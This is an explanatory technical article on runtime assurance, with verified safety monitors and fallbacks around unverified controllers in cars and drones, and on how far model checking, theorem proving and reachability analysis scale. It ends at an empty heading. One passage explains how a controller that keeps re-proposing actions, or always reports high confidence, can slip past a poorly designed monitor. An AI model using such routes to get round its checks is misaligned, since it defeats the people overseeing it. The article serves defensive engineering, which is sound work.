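# Verified safety monitors around unverified controllers, and how far model checking and theorem proving scale

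## Controllers, monitors and the two main ways of proving software correct

Runtime assurance means keeping a machine safe while it runs by putting a small checking component between the machine and the software that controls it. The controlling software may be a neural network or a million-line program, and nobody has proved that it behaves safely. The checking component is small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it does its job. It usually passes the software's commands on unchanged, but it intervenes when the next command could lead to harm that no later action could prevent.

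*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, described the approach as becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in autonomous systems, with uses in road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. The approach appeals to engineers partly because it saves time. Proving a large program correct took experts years, so engineers proved a small part correct and used it to contain the rest. AI systems can now write proofs of program correctness too, which reduces this advantage much more for some kinds of software than for others.

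### The control loop

A controller senses, decides and acts in a loop. In a car driving towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane, sensors measure the car's speed and its distance from the lorry ten times a second. The controller picks an acceleration or a braking force, and the engine or the brakes apply it until the next measurement arrives. Engineers call the physical system, here the car, the plant. Its speed and distance from the lorry make up its state. The controller in this car is a neural network that learned to drive from recorded examples. It is an unverified controller, a complex component that normally chooses the actions and about which nobody has proved anything.

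Runtime assurance changes the loop in one place, between deciding and acting. A monitor receives the current state and the action that the controller proposes, and checks whether the action is acceptable. If so, the action goes through. If not, a fallback controller takes over, which for this car can be a few lines of code that apply the brakes fully. The monitor and the fallback together form the guard, the part that engineers set out to verify. (Other authors write of a primary and a backup controller, or of a generator and a gate.)

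Hobbs and colleagues treat the guard as a mathematical function that takes the state and the desired input and returns the input that the plant actually receives. The guard should keep the state within the safety constraints and, when more than one input would do that, return the one closest to the desired input.

### Stating what must never happen

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An example is "The distance between the car and the lorry is always greater than zero." "Drive carefully" is too vague, because no calculation could settle whether a given drive satisfies it.

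This specification is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the idea: any run that violates a safety property has an identifiable point at which the bad thing, such as a collision, has happened and no continuation can repair it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, because after any finite stretch of driving the car may still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a system's runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. A guard of this kind secures only the safety part, so a car whose brakes never release would satisfy the specification even though it never moves.

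Both terms entered the study of programs through a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that existing notions of correctness suited programs that compute an answer and stop, but few of the algorithms in question were supposed to stop. Like those algorithms, a car's controller does not compute a final answer.

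To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it holds for as long as the system runs. Lamport's stricter name for this is an inductive invariant. The condition "the car has not hit the lorry" is too weak. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A usable invariant is that the car could still stop in time if it braked fully from now on. The states that satisfy this condition form the recoverable set, from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), engineers commonly confuse this set with the larger set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet, and a monitor that trips only at the edge of the larger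 set trips too late.

A test records what happens when the car, or a simulation of it, is put in one situation, while a proof covers every situation that the model of the car allows. Distance and speed vary continuously, so no number of test drives can cover every case, and the failures that matter may be very rare. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it is expected about once in a billion flight hours (a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour), and a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, raised a related objection to testing computers by having teams attack them. An attack can reveal a flaw, but if it fails, the security of the system remains unknown. Test drives do have the advantage of using the real car, including its worn brake pads,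 while a proof applies only to a description of the car.

### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking automatically searches the states of a model for violations of a specification. The engineer supplies the specification and the model, which fixes the states in which the system can start and the states that can follow each one. For the car, rounding to 200 distances and 40 speeds gives 8,000 states. To cover an unverified controller, the model can let it pick any acceleration at every step. The model checker begins with the starting states and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it prints the steps that led there, so the engineer can replay the failure. If it finds no such state, the specification holds for the model. The engineer's work goes into the model, and includes judging that rounding hides nothing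 important. The method is limited by state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as the model gains variables. Adding a second car with its own distance and speed turns 8,000 states into 64 million.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), it requires a formal statement of the intended behaviour, a model of the program, and proof obligations, which are the separate statements that someone has to prove. For the car with its guard, the obligations would be that the car starts out able to stop, that each pass through the loop leaves it able to stop, and that a car still able to stop has not collided. Distance and speed can remain arbitrary real numbers, because they appear in the argument as symbols. The finished proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle,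 and a small trusted program, called the kernel in Lean, checks every inference in it.

Finding a proof can be very hard, while checking one takes little effort and does not depend on who found it. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

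Until recently, finding a proof that software is correct was a job for specialists. Metz reported in *Cyber Defence* that verifying software by hand takes years, and that several companies were building AI systems that could do it in hours or days. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) uses Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool not specialised for theorem proving, to write the complete proof of a lemma, an intermediate statement in a larger proof. Metz points out that someone must still write the specification first.

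### Controllers without a specification

Learned controllers make that requirement hard to meet. A hand-written braking program has parts with specific purposes. If one function estimates the stopping distance, an engineer can write down what it should return and prove that it does. A neural network has no such parts, because training adjusts its numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples, and no line of code tells it to brake when a lorry is near. The network as a whole usually lacks a specification too, since nobody can define in symbols what counts as a lorry in a camera image. Making proofs easier to produce helps little when there is no statement to prove.

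Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make this argument about vehicles and drones that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. They recommend keeping formal proof for the components and interfaces whose correctness engineers can state, and surrounding the learned controller with a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller. Proving a neural controller safe is sometimes possible, and they cite proofs for controllers combined with a model of the plant, including one for an emergency braking system. But each proof applies to one particular network and doesn't carry over to the new network that further training produces.

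### Verifying only the guard

Suppose engineers leave the network as it is and verify the monitor instead. The monitor passes the network's proposed action only if, after a tenth of a second of that action, the car could still stop short of the lorry by braking fully. Otherwise the fallback brakes.

The proof is an induction over the steps of the loop. At the start the car can stop. At each later step, either the monitor approved the action, in which case its rule ensures that the car can still stop, or the fallback braked fully for a tenth of a second, and a car that could stop by full braking before that step can still do so after it. The invariant therefore holds at every step, and the car never reaches the lorry. The proof does not depend on how the network behaves, so it holds even if the network is faulty or hostile. For the same reason, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, verification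 becomes no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller.

They obtain a conditional guarantee. If the model describes the car correctly, the sensors report its true state and the fallback works as assumed, then no action of the controller can cause the specified harm. Any of these conditions can fail. On ice, for example, the brakes slow the car less than the model predicts, so the monitor allows actions it should refuse. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant gap between model and reality invalidates the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the specified harm. A monitor that keeps the car from hitting the lorry ahead does not protect the driver behind, who may not expect an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in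 the controller itself.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out conditions under which the guarantee really is independent of the controller. The controller must have no route to the engine and brakes except through the monitor. The monitor must determine a set of permitted actions from what it can observe, and a separate argument, made at design time, must cover the fallback. The probability of a violation in a run of T steps is then at most

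α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where each α bounds the probability that the permitted set at that step contains even one unsafe action, and η bounds the probability that the design-time argument fails. An unsafe action here is one that breaks the specification or takes the car out of the fallback's reach. No term refers to the controller. The bound therefore survives retraining, and it would survive someone swapping in a hostile controller halfway through the run.

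The phrase "even one" excludes a method that Wan and colleagues describe as widely used, in which the monitor runs a separate statistical test on each proposed action. Many planners respond to a refusal by proposing another action, which gives the test another chance to err. If the test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten proposals, and about 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the controller is not hostile, as long as it keeps proposing actions. Waiving the check whenever the controller reports high confidence is worse, because a faulty controller can report high confidence every time.

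Computer security has had a version of this design since 1972. Anderson's panel was considering computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might be a malicious programmer. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for people to be sure they had analysed and tested it completely. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting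 software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

The requirements carry over to the car almost unchanged, and the second, the ban on bypasses, appears in Wan and colleagues' theorem. Refusing to open a file leaves the file as it was, but a car at speed keeps moving while the monitor refuses, so every refusal has to come with an action, which the fallback supplies. Anderson's limit on size depends on what analysts can check completely with the tools they have, and in 1972 a program of 200,000 instructions was far too large.

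## How model checking works and where it stops scaling

A monitor's own logic can be small enough for a computer to examine completely. Suppose the monitor in the car has three modes. In normal mode, it passes the network's actions through. In braking mode, the fallback has control. In waiting mode, the trouble seems to be over, but the fallback keeps control for one second before the monitor lets the network drive again. Two yes/no flags record whether the latest sensor reading arrived on time and whether the latest proposed action passed the check. A timer runs from 0 to 9 during the wait and stays at 0 otherwise. A state is one combination of these values, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 120 states. The specification is that the monitor is never in normal mode while the latest reading is late.

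An explicit-state model checker, the simplest kind, keeps a queue of states to examine and a visited set of every state it has seen. It first adds the starting state (normal mode, both flags good, timer at 0) to both. Then it removes the state at the front of the queue and works out its successors, the states that could follow a tenth of a second later, one for each possible combination of flag values. It discards any successor already in the visited set. It tests each new one against the specification, adds it to the queue and the visited set, and records which state led to it. It repeats these steps until the queue is empty.

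Suppose the programmer made a mistake, so that when the timer reaches 9, the monitor returns to normal mode without checking the flags. Twelve steps from the start, the search reaches a state in normal mode with a late reading. The checker follows its records back to the start and prints the counterexample trace: a late reading, one step of braking, ten of waiting, and another late reading as the wait ends. The trace is as short as possible because the queue makes the search try all shorter runs first. A test drive would have exposed the mistake only if a reading was late at exactly that tick.

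Once the programmer makes the monitor return to braking whenever a flag is bad, the search finds only 14 states, and the other 106 combinations cannot occur. The 14 states are the monitor's reachable set, and membership in that set is an invariant.

### State explosion

Adding the controller to the model can make the number of states far too large to search explicitly. Suppose the controller has only ten 32-bit variables, far fewer than any real driving program. Those variables have 2³²⁰ possible combinations of values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Combining each with each of the monitor's 120 states gives about 2.6 × 10⁹⁸ states. A computer that had examined a billion states per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the combinations may be unreachable, as most of the monitor's were, but explicit search can establish this only by visiting every reachable state.

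Programs that run side by side cause the same growth, because any of them may take the next step and the model has to cover every combination of states they can reach. If n programs have m states each, together they can have mⁿ. Five programs of the monitor's size can have about 25 billion joint states, and ten can have about 6 × 10²⁰.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) put the practical range of explicit search at around a million states. Computers have much more memory now, but each bit added to a model can double the number of states, so ten times the memory allows only about three more bits, and a thousand times allows about ten.

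### What no algorithm can do

Some of this difficulty can't be removed, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever release a car's brakes. If a program never touches the brakes and we add a last line that releases them, the new program releases the brakes exactly when the original finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program releases the brakes could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

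These results concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a search would eventually end, but even a short program can have an enormous number of them. Deciding whether such a program can reach a bad state is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. This is because a compact program can carry out any such computation and enter the bad state if the answer is yes. A checker that was fast on every compact program could therefore solve all those problems quickly. Hardly anyone believes this is possible, though nobody has proved that it isn't. Clarke and colleagues conclude that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

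The limits apply to AI systems as much as to any other program. Every tool will fail on some inputs by running out of time, giving up or raising false alarms, but this does not mean that a particular controller is hard to check. Tools make progress by exploiting regularities that real designs tend to have.

### Searching without listing every state

Decision diagrams exploit regularity in the data. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions about the individual bits of a state, asked in a fixed order, that determines whether the state belongs to a given set. The program that builds the diagram merges identical parts. For example, the set of all values of the controller's 320 bits with an even number of ones has 2³¹⁹ members, but its diagram needs only 639 questions, because each step depends only on whether the count so far is odd or even. In 1987 Ken McMillan, then a graduate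 student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a model checker could work on such diagrams directly. The checker computes the successors of a whole set of states in one operation and repeats this until the set stops growing. According to Clarke and colleagues, the method soon handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and refinements raised that to more than 10¹²⁰.

The size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. To check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that tests each pair of corresponding bits in turn needs about a hundred nodes, while one that tests all of one number's bits first needs nearly 13 billion. Finding a good order is difficult, and for some functions none exists. In the standard example, the diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the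 numbers, whatever the order. The number of states in a system is therefore a poor guide to how hard the system is to check.

Partial-order reduction cuts the number of states a model checker must explore when programs run side by side. If one program writes to its own log while another reads a sensor, the two steps lead to the same state in either order, so the checker can follow one order and skip the other. In the best case, every step is private to its program. Ten programs that each take ten such steps have 11¹⁰ joint states, about 26 billion, but a single order passes through only 101 of them. The reduction shrinks as the programs share more data, because the order of two steps then affects the result. Clarke and colleagues count this among the most successful techniques for concurrent software, and the model checker SPIN relies on it.

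Bounded model checking asks a more modest question, whether any run of at most k steps goes wrong. The checker makes a copy of the system's variables for each step, s₀ to s_k, and builds the formula

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(s_k))

where I holds for starting states, T for pairs in which the second state can follow the first, and B for states that violate the specification. (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or".) It passes this to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Any values it finds spell out a counterexample trace. Solvers still take exponential time on some formulas, but they have become remarkably good at the ones that engineers produce. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, which led to a formula with 4 million variables and 12 million clauses. The solver found the shortest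 bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

If the solver finds no violation, the specification holds for k steps but may fail on the next. The faulty monitor above would have passed with a bound of 11. A large enough bound always exists to make the check a proof, because the shortest path to a bad state never repeats a state, but finding a usable bound tends to be as hard as the original problem.

Abstraction shrinks the model before the search begins. If a program brakes whenever the speed exceeds 30, the checker may be able to replace a 32-bit speed with the single fact "the speed exceeds 30", which reduces 2³² values to two. The simplified model must include a counterpart of every real run, but it may also include runs the program could never perform. If the simplified model never violates a safety property, neither does the program. If it does violate the property, the checker replays the violating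 trace on the real program. When the trace is impossible there, the checker uses it to choose another fact to track, perhaps "the brakes are already on", and tries again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It works well when a few facts are enough to determine whether the property holds. When correctness depends on exact values, such as the sum of a long column of figures, the loop keeps adding facts until the model is again too big to search, or never ends.

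Verifying only the guard is a drastic abstraction. The model drops all 320 bits of the controller's state and lets the controller propose anything. The flag for a passed check can then take either value at every step, and the number of states falls from 2.6 × 10⁹⁸ back to 120. When a refinement tool finds a violation that the real controller could never cause, it restores some of the controller's details. Engineers who build a guard change the monitor instead, which keeps the model small.

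### Proof by induction

A checker can sometimes skip the search. In the corrected monitor, for example, the specification is already an inductive invariant, and a solver can confirm this with one query about a single step.

Most specifications are too weak for that, as "the car has not hit the lorry" was. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-phase commit, a protocol by which several computers agree either to carry out a transaction or to abort it. Part of the specification is that no computer has aborted unless a shared abort flag is raised. Suppose one computer has received the signal to abort, but the flag is down. This state satisfies the specification, but the computer's next step violates it. The protocol can never reach this state, but a solver that checks one step at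 a time can't determine that, so a person or a tool has to supply an extra condition that rules the state out.

IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds such conditions automatically, and its solver never has to reason about more than one step at a time. It maintains a series of frames, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the starting states, and each later Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach within i steps, usually along with many that it cannot. IC3 searches the last frame for a state one step away from a violation. If it finds one, it looks for a predecessor in the frame before and continues backwards. A chain that reaches a starting state is a real counterexample. If some state in the chain has no predecessor in the preceding frame, IC3 adds a clause that excludes that state, then shortens the clause as far as it can so that it excludes many similar states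 as well. IC3 also checks periodically whether existing clauses can be added to later frames. When two neighbouring frames become identical, no step leads out of them, and their shared description is an inductive invariant.

IC3's weak point is the language it uses for invariants. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders, (a + b) + c and (a + c) + b, and should always get the same result. The circuit holds the intermediate values in four registers, and the invariant r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄ proves it correct. Standard IC3 has to express this invariant as clauses about individual bits. The lowest bits alone take eight clauses, because an even number of them must be ones (a kind of condition that decision diagrams handle easily). Every higher bit depends on the carries from all the bits below it, so the number of clauses grows at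 least in proportion to 2ᵂ for W-bit numbers, reaching billions at 32 bits.

### How far the tools get

The Hardware Model Checking Competition, held 13 times between 2007 and 2025, provides public measurements of how well model checkers perform. For the 2025 edition, the organisers collected more than 20,000 problems, discarded those that every entrant solved within ten seconds, and sampled from the rest. Each tool had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine with 120 gigabytes of memory. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the best tool, rIC3, solved 274 of 330 safety problems stated in terms of single bits. Su and two colleagues entered rIC3, which builds on IC3. Problems with arrays, which describe memories, were much harder, and the best tool solved 165 of 310. Across the tracks that describe circuits in terms of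 whole numbers and arrays, 171 of 640 problems were not solved by any tool.

More computing time would probably not have changed those figures much. *EvolveGen* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) looked at how long the model checker Pono took on the 2024 problems and found that most were either solved in under 100 seconds or still unsolved after an hour. A small increase in a design's size can therefore turn a problem that Pono solves quickly into one it can't solve within an hour.

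Model checkers' answers have become more trustworthy. In the single-bit safety track of the Hardware Model Checking Competition, a tool that reports that a specification holds must now supply a certificate that a separate program can check. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the tools could produce compact certificates and that checking them added very little work. The checks are worth having because 9 of the 992 certificates submitted in 2025 were wrong.

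### Language models that propose invariants

A person who understands the adder can immediately write down the invariant that IC3 struggles to find, so a language model might be able to as well. Several groups have tried this since 2025. The language model reads the design and proposes candidate invariants, and a solver checks them, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

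Su and colleagues tested the idea on three small open-source processors, each described in 1,300 to 3,200 lines of code. A standard test suite generates 222 checks that the processors follow their specification. Conventional engines settled 146 of these, each within five hours. A combination of GPT-5.2 and rIC3 proved 43 of the remaining 76, one of them after its time limit. The other 42 proofs took between 14 minutes and a little over four hours, and each needed at most 44 added conditions.

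The 33 failures all came from one processor, SERV, which works on numbers one bit at a time. A single addition takes it dozens of clock cycles, so a mistake in a proposed condition may show up only after almost a hundred steps, too deep for bounded checking to catch. The method also failed on real 32-bit multiplication, which was already the classic obstacle for decision diagrams. Even a well-chosen invariant does not help if the solver cannot finish checking it. The proofs for the multiply and divide instructions succeeded only because the test suite replaces the arithmetic with simple bitwise operations.

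In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) report that proposals from six language models led to proofs for 98 of 109 hardware problems. Their method solved 27 of the 31 problems that at least one of three leading conventional tools had failed to prove within ten minutes. Their timings show, however, that the three tools together solved 30 of these 31 within an hour, so an engineer who already ran all three would have gained only one proof. Su and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they started with problems on which every conventional engine they tried had failed.

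The method seems best suited to distributed protocols, which separate computers use to coordinate. Cao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 propose clauses inside an IC3 loop and found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried. The same model working alone, with a checker reporting each failure back to it, found them for 23. It ran out of time on two-phase commit after 44 attempts. Many of those attempts included the plausible claim that an abort signal means that not everyone voted yes, which can be false if a computer votes yes and then crashes. The checker rejected the whole list of conditions each time without showing which one was wrong. Inside the loop, where the model had to exclude one concrete state at a time, it needed two calls and 171 seconds on the same protocol. A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 27 of the 29 in the same loop, so the division of labour seems to matter more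 than the strength of the model. The best conventional tool solved 26, often faster.

The hardest of the 29 was a protocol based on the one that MongoDB, a widely used database, uses to keep its copies consistent while servers join and leave. It took 4,525 seconds, and a single check by the solver could take more than 400 seconds. All these experiments date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Newer language models will probably propose better conditions, but that alone would not make the solver's checks faster. The designs are also small. The largest processor Su and colleagues handled has about 2,500 lines, while the controllers people want to put behind a guard can reach a million lines.

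### Where industry uses model checking

Chip makers adopted model checking early, and Clarke and colleagues suggest they did so because a tool can translate a circuit's description directly into an exact finite model. A circuit has a fixed number of memory cells and usually a common clock, so the model captures all of its logic. Software is harder to model because someone must first define what every construct of a language like C means, and concurrent programs have no shared clock to limit the possible orders of events.

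Device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to a printer or a disk, are an exception. Microsoft's SLAM project checked them by abstraction refinement. The rules mostly concern the order of calls to the operating system. For instance, a driver must not release a lock it does not hold. Obeying such a rule rarely depends on the data passing through the driver, so a handful of yes/no facts can be enough to check it.

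Cloud companies check designs instead of code. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have done this since 2011 with TLA+, a specification language developed by Lamport, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). By 2023 they had written more than 100 models, according to the TLA+ Conference's *TLA+ at AWS*. Several teams, including those behind the storage service S3 and the database DynamoDB, also use P, a language that describes a design as state machines exchanging messages. Amazon's programmers already thought of systems this way, according to P's *Case Studies*. Protocol designs suit model checking because they have few variables. The MongoDB protocol has five per server, and an engineer can begin with three servers. Bugs in such designs also tend to depend on a rare order of events, which tests seldom reproduce but an exhaustive search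 cannot miss.

A model checking result covers only what the engineers put in the model. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion of an outage that involved DynamoDB, Markus quotes Amazon's own account of the service, which says that model checking its core replication protocol caught subtle bugs before the code went into use. A model of that protocol can't rule out faults elsewhere in the service. Checking a protocol with three servers also doesn't prove that it works with five. Cao and colleagues used a theorem prover to cover larger numbers of servers for their 29 protocols, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs.

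The mode logic of a monitor resembles these cases because it is finite and small, and its specification fits in a sentence. The 120-state model treats the flag for a passed check as a single bit that may take either value, but in the car that flag stands for a calculation of whether the brakes can still stop the car in time. Distance and speed vary continuously, so no search can list all their values.

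## Verifying physical motion and neural controllers directly

A model checker steps from each state to its successors, but a car moves continuously, so it has no next state. Rounding creates one, but it can hide a crash. Suppose a model updates every tenth of a second and rounds distance to the nearest metre. A car approaching a lorry at one metre per second covers ten centimetres in each step, which rounds to zero. The car in the model never moves, so an exhaustive search finds no collision, even though the real car hits the lorry.

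The model can avoid this mistake by letting the car either stay in its one-metre cell or move to the next one at every step. It then covers every real run, but it also includes impossible ones, such as a car travelling ten metres in a second at a speed of one metre per second. Much of the work on continuous motion is about limiting such impossible runs.

### Hybrid systems and undecidability

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a car whose guard can apply the brakes. The standard model, a hybrid automaton, has a finite number of modes, such as driving and braking. Within a mode, the variables change continuously according to that mode's laws. The system can jump to another mode when a stated condition holds, and the jump may reset some variables.

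The simplest interesting case is a timed automaton, whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. An algorithm can always determine whether a timed automaton can reach a given bad state. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1995), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in general once the automaton has even one stopwatch, a clock that it can pause. Such an automaton can simulate any program that works with two counters, and two counters are enough to carry out any computation, so an algorithm that decided what the automaton can reach would solve Turing's halting problem. The simulation stores a counter in the exact value of a continuous variable, for instance the number n as 1/2ⁿ. The halting problem is decidable in principle for a real computer because its memory is finite, but a variable with unlimited precision can hold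 unlimited information.

Henzinger and colleagues also found a larger class for which an algorithm exists. Each variable may change at any rate within fixed limits. In the journal version's water tank example (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998), the level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. The automaton must never compare two variables that have different limits, and whenever a variable's limits change, it must reset that variable to a value from a fixed range. Physical quantities rarely satisfy the last rule, since a tank's water level does not jump when a valve opens and a car's speed does not reset when the brakes come on.

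Limiting the analysis to a fixed time, such as the seconds an emergency stop takes, helps only for some systems. Brihaye, Doyen and Geeraerts (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, proved that an algorithm can decide whether a state is reachable within a time limit for automata with fixed rate limits if no variable ever decreases, but that no such algorithm exists if variables can both rise and fall. As with ordinary programs, these results limit general tools and do not make any particular car or tank hard to analyse.

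### Enclosing the reachable set

Most tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. The tool starts with a simple shape around the possible starting states. It computes a shape that encloses everywhere those states could go during the next short interval, then repeats from there. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe region, the plant is safe for the time covered. If one does, the plant may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only states it can't reach. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA among the tools built for this purpose.

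The excess can grow very quickly. When a weight bounces on a spring without friction, a plot of its position against its speed, in suitable units, shows every state moving round a circle at the same rate and returning to its starting point after one full bounce. Suppose the starting states fill a square with sides of length 1, and the tool can store only upright boxes. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands at 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. The tool stores only this larger box, so the next eighth of a turn enlarges it by the same factor. After one bounce, the box has sides of length 16 and 256 times the area of the true set. Smaller steps make this worse, and with a hundred steps per bounce the sides grow to more than 360.

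A tool that can store tilted shapes avoids this error because the spring is a linear system, meaning that the rate at which each variable changes is a weighted sum of the variables. Linear motion turns a parallelogram into another parallelogram, so the tool never has to draw a looser shape around it. The same holds for affine systems, which add constants to the sums. In a linear system, the motion from any starting state is also a weighted sum of the motions from a few basic starting states, which the tool can compute separately.

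This structure makes it possible to verify very large models. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) saved time by computing only the combinations of variables that mattered to the specification. In the extreme case, where the problem had enough structure, they analysed a system with a billion variables. Their method checks safety only at specific moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) also covers the moments in between, for systems with tens of thousands of variables, with a modest loss of accuracy.

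This pattern fits a car that brakes in a straight line but not one that steers, because the steering car's sideways speed is v sin θ, where v is its speed and θ its heading, which is not a weighted sum. Cars that start with slightly different headings spread out along a curve, and no parallelogram fits a curve exactly. If the tool replaces the curve with a straight line and adds a margin for the error, the margin grows roughly with the square of the set's width. A loose enclosure at one step therefore makes the next one looser, and the enclosure may soon cover the whole road. Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces keeps the margins small, but halving it in every variable gives 64 pieces for six variables and 4,096 for twelve.

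### The cost of Hamilton–Jacobi grids

Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can handle nonlinear motion and sets of any shape. It works backwards from the collision and asks from which states the plant could still avoid it. Bansal and colleagues describe the calculation as a game in which one player controls the plant and the other controls disturbances such as wind. Let g(x) be the distance to the nearest obstacle in state x, with negative values for a collision. In discrete steps, the calculation sets V₀(x) = g(x) and then repeats

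V_{k+1}(x) = min( g(x), max_a min_b V_k(x′) )

where x′ is the state a moment later if the controller chooses action a and the disturbance chooses b. After k steps, V(x) is the smallest clearance that the plant will have over that period if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible for it. Wherever V is positive, a safe course of action exists, and the maximising action a is a controller that follows it. Over a long enough period these states make up the recoverable set, which a guard can use to decide when its fallback must take over.

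To calculate V, a computer usually stores its value at every point of a grid, and each additional variable multiplies the number of points. The table assumes 100 points per variable, 4 bytes per point and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

| Variables | Grid points | Memory | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (car behind a lorry) | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
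| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 12 (quadrotor) | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, needs twelve variables to describe its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit of the grid method at about five variables. A computer a hundred times faster would raise that limit by only one variable.

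Some plants can be split into smaller systems. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor that is nearly hovering. Motion along each horizontal axis involves four variables and vertical motion involves two, so three small grids with about 2 × 10⁸ points in total can replace one with 10²⁰. Obstacles can prevent this split, because whether the drone hits a sphere depends on all three coordinates at once. In November 2026, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* still described the true solution for a ten-variable quadrotor among spheres as infeasible to compute on a grid.

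Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues did this for problems with up to 80 variables in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026). The networks' estimates are sometimes wrong. In the quadrotor experiments of November 2026, the best method led to collisions in 0.004% to 0.16% of simulated flights, depending on the setting, and a competing method reached 13.2% in one setting. A guarantee from such a network requires a proof about the network itself, as it does for a neural controller.

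### Proving properties of a neural network

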